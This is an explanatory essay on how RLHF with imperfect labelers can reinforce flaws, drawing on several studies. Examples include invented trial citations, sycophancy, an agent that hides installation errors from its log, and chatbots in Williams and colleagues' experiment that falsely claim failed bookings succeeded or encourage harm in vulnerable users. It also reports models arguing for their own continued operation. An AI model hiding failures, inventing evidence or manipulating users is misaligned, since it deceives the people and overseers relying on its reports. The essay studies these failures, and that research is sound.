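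A few glaring cases that labelers always catch won't protect a developer, because a policy can learn to avoid those and keep the plausible ones. When training pushes weakly, the average difference in reward between flawed and sound answers determines whether the flaw becomes more or less common. When training pushes harder, the best-scoring flawed answers matter most. If half the policy's answers initially contain an invented trial and $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the ideal policy in this example invents a trial 57% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that to 98%.

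Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour a flaw, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that went along with the mistake scored higher on average. Some of those scores may reflect an imitation gap, which fresh labels would narrow. Still, the variation between questions suggests that labelers can catch a flaw on one question and miss it on another, so a single detection rate for "sycophancy" or "invented citations" could be misleading.

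### Why unlimited comparisons teach the appearance

The detection rate treats noticing a flaw as a matter of chance. Labelers also form opinions about what they can't see, and those opinions affect what they reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what follows when labelers see only part of what a policy did. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the labeler, and $O(s)$ the part that the labeler observes. On seeing $O(s)$, the labeler considers what might have happened and gives each possibility $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$. The value they see in $s$ is the average over those possibilities:

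$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose an answer that cites a real trial is worth 2, one that cites an invented trial is worth −2, and labelers who don't look trials up believe that 80% of them are real. These labelers can't tell the two answers apart, so they value both at $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$.

When these labelers compare two pieces of behaviour, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. With unlimited comparisons, the developer knows the exact probability of each choice. Taking its log-odds recovers the difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$ between any two cases, up to a scale factor. The training method assumes that labelers saw everything, so it treats this difference as a difference in true value. Proposition 4.1 in the paper states the consequence: a policy is optimal under RLHF with infinite comparison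 data if it maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good its behaviour looks. The imitation gap here is zero, and all the remaining error is judgement gap. (Whether a developer who knew the labelers' beliefs could correct for them is a separate question.)

Theorem 4.5 describes the form the damage takes. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of what policy $\pi$ does and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average apparent value. Let $\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)$ be the average amount by which labelers overrate its behaviour, counting zero when they don't, and $\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underrate it. In any single case, the apparent value minus the true value equals the overrating minus the underrating, and averaging over cases gives

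$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Suppose no policy both looks best and is best. Then the best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. Labelers must therefore overrate it more than they would overrate the truly best policy, underrate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the two possibilities *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another, if labelers overrate it more and it looks better to them. It shows overjustification, relative to another, if labelers underrate it less but it is truly worse, so it sacrifices true performance to make a good impression. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in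 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If the student describes the work for the whole hour, the supervisor is better informed, but the student is worse off because no time is left for planning. Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive, since the definition refers only to what labelers come to believe and what the training rewards.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the same behaviour always produces the same observation, the labeler weighs possibilities as the formula describes, and training finds the policy that looks best. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't calculate expected values like this, and that nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a complicated setting. They regard the assumption about how labelers choose as optimistic and expect real labelers to cause problems at least as bad. Real training also often stops well short of the best-looking policy.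 The theorem doesn't quantify the loss, which may be zero if the policy that looks best is in fact the best.

### How hiding an error message becomes optimal

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that runs on top of them. The labeler sees only the log. A normal installation command logs both successes and failures, but the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. Then a successful installation looks normal and a failed one leaves no trace. The labeler dislikes hidden failures more than logged ones, by an amount $r$.

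| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | What the log adds | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA | 11 | A success message | 11 |
| Fails and logs the error | −4 | An error message | −4 |
| Stops without trying | 1 | Nothing | $1 - p_H(5+r)$ |
| Fails and hides the error | $-4-r$ | Nothing | $1 - p_H(5+r)$ |

Here $p_H$ is the labeler's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log ends after the drivers. The last two rows have the same apparent value because they produce the same log. A hidden failure looks better than an open one if $1 - p_H(5+r) > -4$, which simplifies to

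$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r$ is 1, the limit is 83%. A labeler who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure still values it at −3.8, slightly above the −4 for an honest error message. Even a suspicious labeler can therefore prefer the silent log, because an error message makes the failure certain, while a silent log leaves some chance that nothing went wrong.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, $r$ is 1 and the labeler's suspicion is 20%. An agent that logs its errors is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth the same. An agent that hides them is worth 3.0 but appears to be worth 5.4, so training favours the worse agent. Collecting more comparisons of the same logs changes none of these figures. Lang and colleagues ran the example with a simulated labeler, and the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This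 confirms the algebra but doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

### Earlier statements of the argument

Researchers raised this worry before these proofs. Lang and colleagues trace it to OpenAI's robot hand, which seemed from the camera's angle to grasp an object. They also cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, which argued that people who see only part of a situation need a way to get the information an AI system has about the rest. Other work focused on the labelers' beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions a 2020 proposal by Gong and Zhang that doesn't assume people understand how their environment works, and tries to infer their mistaken beliefs along with their goals.

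Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. They class this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They class careless mistakes and missing information as tractable, because developers can reduce both within RLHF.

Lang and colleagues also observe that too little time or attention can have the same effect as missing information, so their result applies well beyond software logs. A labeler who has three minutes and doesn't plan to look up a citation is in much the same position as one who can't look it up.

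One of their examples involves an overlooked virtue instead of an overlooked flaw. Labelers always recognise that an action of type A is worth 1. An action of type B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing. A therefore wins 60% of direct comparisons, even though B is always worth ten times as much. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores B 0.41 below A, and more comparisons will confirm that ranking. Each comparison records only which option wins, so a labeler's strong preference for B counts no more than another's slight preference for A.

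Casper and colleagues also warn that training and evaluation tend to fail together, because developers normally evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the results.

### What if labelers grow suspicious?

The argument so far assumes that labelers' beliefs stay fixed. Lang and colleagues assume a labeler without memory, who interprets a silent log the same way on the thousandth comparison as on the first. This is plausible for ordinary labeling, because labelers rarely find out which of their choices were wrong. Someone who accepts an invented trial moves on to the next pair. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers were an exception, because they received feedback during their training.

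Labelers' beliefs can change even without such feedback. A labeler who sees the same obscure journal in 40 answers may start to wonder about it. But the change won't necessarily bring them closer to the truth. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites 2008 work by Kőszegi and Rabin for the claim that even a small amount of unrepresentative data can bias later preferences.

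Lang and colleagues prove that the judgement gap in their model disappears, so that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$, if the labeler knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons flawlessly about probabilities. Such a labeler wouldn't need to look at the log, because they could calculate the policy's average value from what they know about it. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic.

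Refreshes add another difficulty because the policy changes after the labelers have learned about it. Suppose $r$ is 5, so hiding errors increases the agent's expected reward if suspicion is below 50%. If labelers discover that the current agent hides every failure, they will correctly treat each silent log as a failure, and the next reward model will favour honest error messages. The retrained agent stops hiding errors. Labelers who keep up with this change will then stop suspecting silent logs, and a reward model trained only on their latest labels would reward hiding errors again. Keeping the older labels in the training data should reduce this swing. I know of no experiment that has followed labelers through such a cycle.

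Suspicion that doesn't separate good behaviour from bad causes its own problems. In the magnesium example, a general distrust of citations lowers $q$ without raising the detection rate. If $q$ falls from 0.8 to 0.45, answers with invented trials lose most of their comparisons even if labelers never detect the inventions. But labelers who can't tell real trials from invented ones will mark down both, and the policy may learn to stop citing evidence.

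Unfair suspicion can affect the software agent in the same way. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only one time in five, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. With $r$ at 5 and suspicion at 60%, stopping appears to be worth −5 because it looks like a hidden failure. Trying the installation with full logging is worth −1 and appears to be. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the error message proves that the agent hid nothing. This overjustification results directly from the labeler's caution.

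In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, no level of trust leads to the right behaviour. An agent can install NumPy, a Python library, with a command that logs only errors. Silence may mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The labeler most wants a quiet, successful installation. If the chance of success is 90%, a success is worth 5 points and a long log subtracts 1, the behaviour that labelers reward changes at 70% trust. Labelers with more trust than that in a quiet success reward an agent that skips the installation, since doing nothing looks the same as success and can't produce an error message. If they have less trust, they reward an agent that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove it did the work.

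Labelers can't always avoid such traps by choosing more cleverly, even with a rule that doesn't use expected values, as a small counterexample from Lang and colleagues shows. In a magnesium version of their example, the policy can give the plain answer that the evidence is thin, invent a trial, or search for a real trial and cite it if it finds one. Searching is the best option, but it sometimes finds nothing, and the policy then has to give the plain answer. Labelers can't distinguish a real trial from an invented one, so whatever rule they use, both kinds of citation receive the same score. If that score is higher than the plain answer's, the policy scores best by inventing a trial, because that produces a citation every time. If it is lower, the policy scores best by giving the plain answer and never searching.

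## How does retraining strengthen an exploit the labelers approve?

A policy usually finds an exploit by accident. At first, the labelers may never have compared an answer that cites an invented trial with an honest one. The reward model was trained on comparisons in which answers citing real trials won, and it scores invented trials about as highly because they look the same. Training then makes invented trials more common, so they appear in the new comparisons that the developers ask the labelers to judge. If the labelers catch too few, most of their labels favour the answers with invented trials, and the next reward model rewards those answers because the labelers chose them.

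A refresh can entrench an exploit even if it lowers the exploit's score, as in the earlier example where the lead fell from 2 to 0.85. More labels from the same people will confirm the remaining lead.

### One exploit over three rounds

Take the labelers who catch a fifth of the invented trials, and whose choices give those trials a lead of 0.58 over honest answers. Suppose the original policy invents a trial in 10% of its answers. For the training objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

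$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the score. We set $1/\beta$, the *optimization strength*, to 5. The odds of an invented trial then rise by a factor of $e^{5 \times 0.575} \approx 17.8$ (the lead is 0.575 before rounding). They start at 1 to 9 and end at about 2 to 1, so the policy now invents a trial in 66% of its answers.

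The developers then collect comparisons on this policy from the same labelers, so the lead is again 0.58. If the next round starts from this policy and also uses it as the reference model, the odds rise by another factor of 17.8.

| Policy | Answers with an invented trial | Mixed pairs | Pairs with two invented trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| After one round | 66% | 45% | 44% |
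| After two rounds | 97% | 5% | 95% |

If the labelers catch half of the inventions, the lead is −0.41 and, by the same calculation, the share falls from 10% to about 1.4% after one round and 0.2% after two.

The rise from 66% to 97% depends on the reference model. If the developers return to the original policy each time, every round ends at 66%, because the lead and the starting odds are the same. Wolf and colleagues' simulations also favoured restarting, though for a different reason. Restarting limits how far the exploit spreads but doesn't remove the reward for it.

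Continuing from the latest policy also lets rare exploits become more common with each round. An exploit that starts in one answer in a thousand reaches 1.7% of answers after one round, 24% after two and 85% after three. A developer who inspects a few dozen answers after the first round will probably not see it.

The percentages are only illustrative, since real training rarely reaches the best possible policy, but the direction of change depends on whether the lead is positive or negative.

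### How mixed pairs run out

If a share $p$ of the policy's answers contains the exploit and the developers sample two answers independently, a share $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs is mixed. That share peaks at 50% when half the answers contain the exploit and falls towards zero as the exploit becomes very rare or nearly universal.

Only mixed pairs, where one answer has an invented trial and the other doesn't, compare the exploit with its alternative. If every answer with an invented trial gets 3 extra points, the difference between the scores doesn't change in a pair where both answers have one, so the Bradley-Terry formula makes the same prediction. Labels on those pairs therefore fit a reward model that rewards invented trials exactly as well as one that penalizes them.

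When both answers in a pair cite invented trials, the labeler's choice teaches the reward model which inventions are more convincing. A labeler who sees an absurd journal in one answer and a plausible one in the other will pick the answer with the plausible one. When 95% of the pairs are of this kind, the developers are mostly paying for labels that help the language model invent more convincing trials.

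The scarcity of mixed pairs matters most if the labelers later improve. Suppose the developers collect 10,000 comparisons on each of the three policies in the table and pool them. The first two batches contain about 6,260 mixed pairs, and the invented trial won 64% of them. Before the third batch, the labelers get better tools and catch 80% of inventions, so an invented trial wins only 16% of mixed pairs. But the third batch has only about 540 such pairs. Invented trials therefore win 60% of the mixed pairs in the pooled data, and the new reward model still favours them. The developers would need nearly 48,000 comparisons from the improved labelers to bring the pooled win rate down to 50%.

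They could instead discard the old labels, since 540 mixed pairs are enough to establish a preference this clear, but they would lose whatever else those labels had taught the reward model. Or they could compare the latest policy's answers with the original policy's, which would make about 88% of the pairs mixed. That helps only if the labelers have improved, because the original labelers would just cast more votes for invented trials.

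Correcting the reward model doesn't immediately correct the policy. Suppose answers with invented trials now score 0.41 below honest ones, and the developers continue training the policy that invents trials 97% of the time. That share falls to 82% after one round, 38% after two and 7% after three. Restarting from the original policy lowers it to 1.4% in one round.

A heavy KL penalty makes this worse. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also holds the policy close to a reference model. According to *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), DPO needs a large penalty when the comparisons are unreliable, and this prevents the large changes needed to correct errors the model has already learned. In the magnesium example, an optimization strength of 1 instead of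 5 would lower the share only from 97% to 96%. The paper's alternative is to use the comparisons to replace bad examples in the training data, then train a new model on the improved data. In simulations, this worked better than DPO for mathematics, coding and safe instruction following.

### What determines how far a flaw spreads?

The magnesium example assumes that all invented trials score alike. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. For the best possible policy, the change in the flaw's frequency on a given prompt is

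$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive when flawed answers get more than their share of the high scores among the reference model's answers. The flaw then becomes more common. Otherwise it becomes rarer or stays as it was. Because the flaw is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to

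$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the share of answers with the flaw before and after training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over flawed and sound answers. If honest answers about magnesium score 0, then $m_0$ is 1 and $m_1$ is 17.8. A share that starts at 10% rises by $0.09 \times 16.8 / 2.68$, or 56 percentage points, as in the table.

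The factor $p(1-p)$ is half the share of mixed pairs, so when a policy gives only one kind of answer, labelers have nothing to compare and training has nothing to reinforce, however the reward model scores the answers. This can help the developer. Shapira and colleagues point out that a policy which confidently corrects a user's false belief every time will not become sycophantic through this mechanism. But once nearly every answer uses the exploit, the shortage of mixed pairs makes the exploit hard to train away.

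They also tested whether the scores predict the effect of selecting high-scoring answers. They separated out the roughly 30–40% of questions on which, as described earlier, agreeing with a user's mistake scored higher on average. They then applied *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, to both groups. Larger values of $N$ made the chosen answer more likely to endorse the mistake on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. A different model had written the answers used to sort the questions, so the prediction didn't depend on one model's habits.

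The evidence is limited to small reward models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, so the two groups may also differ in tone, and a reward model might be giving higher scores for a more encouraging style rather than for agreement. The test also used fixed reward models and collected no new labels, so it supports the account of how a given reward model spreads a flaw but doesn't show what happens over repeated retraining.

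Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason labelers might favour agreement. A labeler who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing answer is correct. This should happen most often when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, so they predict that separating the two jobs would produce less sycophantic reward models. They haven't tested this, and separating them wouldn't help with misconceptions that most people share.

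### Could a penalty stop the spread?

Developers who know about a flaw can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, an answer that agrees with it loses

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the magnesium example, the equivalent penalty is 0.58 points, which equals the lead the labelers gave to invented trials. The policy then invents trials in 10% of its answers, as it did before training. Of all policies that meet this condition, it is the closest to what training would have produced without the penalty, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

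The penalty only preserves the reference model's rate. If the developers apply it after a refresh and use the latest policy as the reference, a rate of 66% stays at 66%. To undo the earlier rise, they would need to go back to the original model or apply a larger penalty.

The developers also need a program that recognises the flaw during training. For sycophancy, the program must detect which answers agree with the user, and the developers must know which prompts contain false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues mention language-model judges, small classifiers and *linear probes*, which look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. They note that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

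For example, suppose the detector always catches one kind of invented trial and always misses another, and the original policy produces both kinds equally often. With the 0.58-point penalty, the share of answers with an invented trial still rises from 10% to 51%, and the detector misses about 95% of those inventions. A second detector with the same blind spot would show hardly any increase in invented trials.

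Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Invented trials are difficult to penalize because a reliable detector would have to look up citations, which the labelers don't do.

### When the flaw comes with a better answer

Labelers can also reinforce a flaw that they can see and don't like. To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answers when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The other didn't mention AI but was unhelpful and told users to do harmful things. The model mentioned AI in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase, compared with 11.8% of its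 answers to other prompts.

The researchers then ran the usual training pipeline. They took 5,120 prompts from the comparisons published by Bai and colleagues, generated four answers to each, and had GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. They then paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%.

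To check whether people would make similar choices to GPT-4.1, the researchers recruited 20 participants on the crowdworking platform Prolific. Each participant picked the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. After the researchers removed seven invalid responses, only the best answer mentioned AI in 36.05% of cases, and only the worst did in 1.31%. So when just one of the two mentioned AI, participants had picked it as the best about 96% of the time. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 was otherwise moderate: they chose the same best answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

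When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its choices preferred the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs. In the training data, the keyword had nearly always appeared in the better answer, and a comparison doesn't record why the labeler chose that answer.

Training against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and DPO had the same result. Only about a fifth of the prompts contain "can you", so the behavior must have spread well beyond the prompts that originally triggered it. Best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy, raised the share from 20% to 60% with 16 answers per prompt. The same method also amplified nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, and arguments for the model's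 own continued operation.

Hahm and colleagues varied the set-up to find the cause:

- **Smaller difference in quality.** When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing from 16 answers still raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, the frequency didn't rise.
- **No trigger phrase.** A policy that mixed both kinds of answers on all prompts went from 45.4% to 97.2%.
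- **Other reward models.** Four public reward models that disliked the keyword in matched pairs still selected more answers containing it, because those answers were better in other ways.
- **Other policies.** The researchers trained new reward models on the biased comparisons and used them on two ordinary models whose better answers did not favour the keyword. Its frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

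They also mixed biased comparisons into ordinary ones. When biased comparisons made up 5% of the data, best-of-N sampling amplified the keyword about as much as it did with the original biased dataset. Old labels can therefore matter even when they make up a small part of the data.

Labelers who choose an invented trial over an honest answer are wrong about which answer is better. The labelers here were right, since an answer that mentions AI too often is better than one that tells the user to do something dangerous. But they never saw a good answer without the keyword, so their labels couldn't show that they would have preferred it. Matched pairs that differ only in the keyword should help in this case, because the same labeler judged most of those correctly. Matched pairs wouldn't help with invented trials if labelers cannot tell those trials from real ones.

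The researchers engineered the link between quality and the keyword, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. A milder pattern does occur in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, where annotators chose the answer with more jargon slightly more often than not, although people disliked jargon in matched pairs.

### Can the pattern be detected?

Hahm and colleagues also proposed a detector that relies on the policy having two distinct kinds of answers. For each prompt, they generated 512 answers and recorded a model's internal representation of each. They looked for the direction that best separated high-scoring from low-scoring answers, then tested whether the answers formed two clusters along it. The detector flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the engineered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts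 was "can you", so the method can also give a clue to the trigger.

The method is less reliable at identifying individual prompts. It found 56% of the prompts that contained the trigger, and 56% of the prompts it flagged did not contain it. One likely reason is that answers without the keyword also vary in quality, so they can form two clusters of their own. The method also needs a policy that still gives answers both with and without the keyword. Once nearly every answer mentions AI, there is no second cluster, so a developer would have to run the test before then.

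### What happened over five refreshes

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether retraining the reward model would correct the habit. After each round, they used the best-performing policy to generate answers to 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank the answers. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and restarted training from the initial policy.

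| Round | Mixed pairs in the pool | Pairs where both answers mention AI | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | 3.1% | Mentions rose rapidly towards 100% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 34.4% | Similar rise |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | Similar rise |
| 4 | 18.4% | 59.4% | Slower rise |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | Rise largely suppressed |

Mixed pairs became rare, much as in the magnesium example. Judging from the figures, only about 3% of the comparisons added for the second round were mixed, because almost every answer now mentioned AI. In the fifth round, the answer with the keyword had still won more than 99% of the mixed pairs in the pool.

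Yet by then the reward model no longer pushed the policy strongly towards the keyword. The exploit received strong reinforcement for three rounds, then lost most of its advantage, even though the labeler and the labeling method stayed the same. This result counts against any claim that retraining with the same labelers must entrench an exploit.

The researchers attribute the change to the falling share of pairs in which only the winner mentioned AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of such pairs didn't fall. The pool grew from 5,120 comparisons to about 15,000 and ended with somewhat more mixed pairs than it started with, but thousands of other comparisons had been added too.

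Comparisons in which both answers mention AI may have helped the reward model separate quality from the keyword. The keyword can't explain why one of these answers wins, so the reward model has to learn what else makes an answer good. It can then use the same features to explain pairs in which only one answer mentions AI, and rely less on the keyword. If this is right, pairs in which both answers share a flaw can be useful when the flaw merely accompanies quality. But the labelers prefer the invented trials themselves, and learning what else they like won't remove that preference.

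The fifth reward model may have become worse at distinguishing the initial policy's good answers from its bad ones, which would weaken the push towards both the keyword and quality. In the fifth round, the policy's answers also improved more slowly, as measured by how often GPT-4.1 preferred them to the initial policy's answers. If the reward model had learned to recognise quality independently of the keyword, the policy should have learned to give good answers without it. Testing the fifth reward model on matched pairs would help to show which explanation is right.

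A sixth refresh could undo the recovery. A policy that mentions AI less often will again produce many mixed pairs, and those pairs will favour the keyword as long as the better answers are the ones that contain it. The recovery may also have depended on restarting from the initial policy, which still gave answers without the keyword. A policy that already used the keyword in every answer would have given training almost nothing else to reinforce.

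Three reward models designed to resist misleading features did not solve the problem. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and the policy trained against it reached 100% mentions. InfoRM and RRM held mentions to at most 59% and 67%, but the policies trained against them won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the initial policy, while the one trained against WARM won more than 90%.

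### How close have experiments come to testing fooled labelers?

No published experiment seems to have retrained a reward model over several rounds using labelers who miss a particular flaw at a known rate, and measured the result with a more accurate judge. Two experiments test parts of the argument.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) controlled how often labels were wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO for three rounds, each time using the previous policy as the reference model. Between rounds, the policy wrote new answers, a larger reward model chose the better ones, and the researchers then reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the policy's answers with those of the model before DPO.

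| Labels reversed | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

When 70% of the labels were wrong, each round made the policy worse, as the argument predicts for labelers who prefer the wrong answer on balance. When half were wrong, the labels carried no information and the policy hardly changed. At 10% and 30%, most labels were still right, so the drop in the third round needs another explanation. Fu and Xue attribute it to errors that build up when each policy becomes the next reference model. When they used a weighted average of the earlier policies as the reference instead, the win rate rose in every round at both error rates. At 70%, it still fell to 46.4%. A better reference model can limit the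 damage from occasional mistakes, but it can't correct for labels that mostly favour the wrong answer.

These errors were spread over every kind of answer, whereas a hidden flaw concentrates them on the answers that contain it. The labels might be right about tone, relevance and completeness, and wrong only about invented trials. The policy's overall win rate could then rise from round to round while invented trials became more common, so a developer who watched only the win rate would miss the problem.

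*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to this situation. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and collected new ratings on the latest version of the model in every round. In one task, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Over the rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.

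New ratings didn't correct the lie because the users rating it still couldn't see the error. The lie resembles the software agent's hidden error message, but here a language model learned the behaviour from repeated feedback. The set-up has no separate reward model, so it can't show whether retraining one would make it more confident. The simulated users also rate whole interactions instead of comparing answers, and the researchers didn't vary how often users discovered the failure.

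In another task by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot gave advice in therapy-like conversations, and only some users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The background information about each user contained hints about whether they were easily led. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while it treated nearly everyone else appropriately. An average over all users would therefore be misleading. They also tried using language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

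## How often do labelers approve flawed answers, and how can that be measured?

The calculations so far have used invented detection rates. Real ones are scarce because measuring them requires knowing which answers are wrong, and developers mostly use human labels for tasks where nobody can check that quickly. Researchers therefore choose tasks that have an answer key and ask people to judge the answers without seeing it.

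### Wrong answers that people accepted

The best-known study of this kind is by Wen and colleagues, who also distinguished the three rewards behind the imitation gap and the judgement gap. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argued for its choice. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three to five people without a time limit had established the right answer. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a programming dataset. The program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

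The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For the reading task they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and a general one, trained on preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, using an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

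Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, earning more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
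| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers than before. The rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rise.

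Training barely improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators didn't reduce their effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Even so, with the task-specific reward model they misjudged 58.5% of all the answers they saw, up from 42.9% and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

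The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, the model sometimes set out to defend one answer before training and ended up arguing for the other. After training, it stayed consistent and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the evaluator's first test, but some written after training passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

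These figures don't translate directly into detection rates, because someone who is guessing will still reject a wrong answer about half the time without noticing the flaw. Labelers in RLHF also compare two answers instead of judging one, and a person who accepts most wrong answers might still prefer the right one when shown both. The study shows how easily people are fooled when they have a few minutes, but not which answer they would have preferred in a comparison.

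### Did ordinary training cause the rise?

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as an unintended result of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the study, but noticed that the models they trained with its code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

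They traced this to missing information. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. Since the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, about the only thing the policy could improve was how convincing it sounded.

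Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

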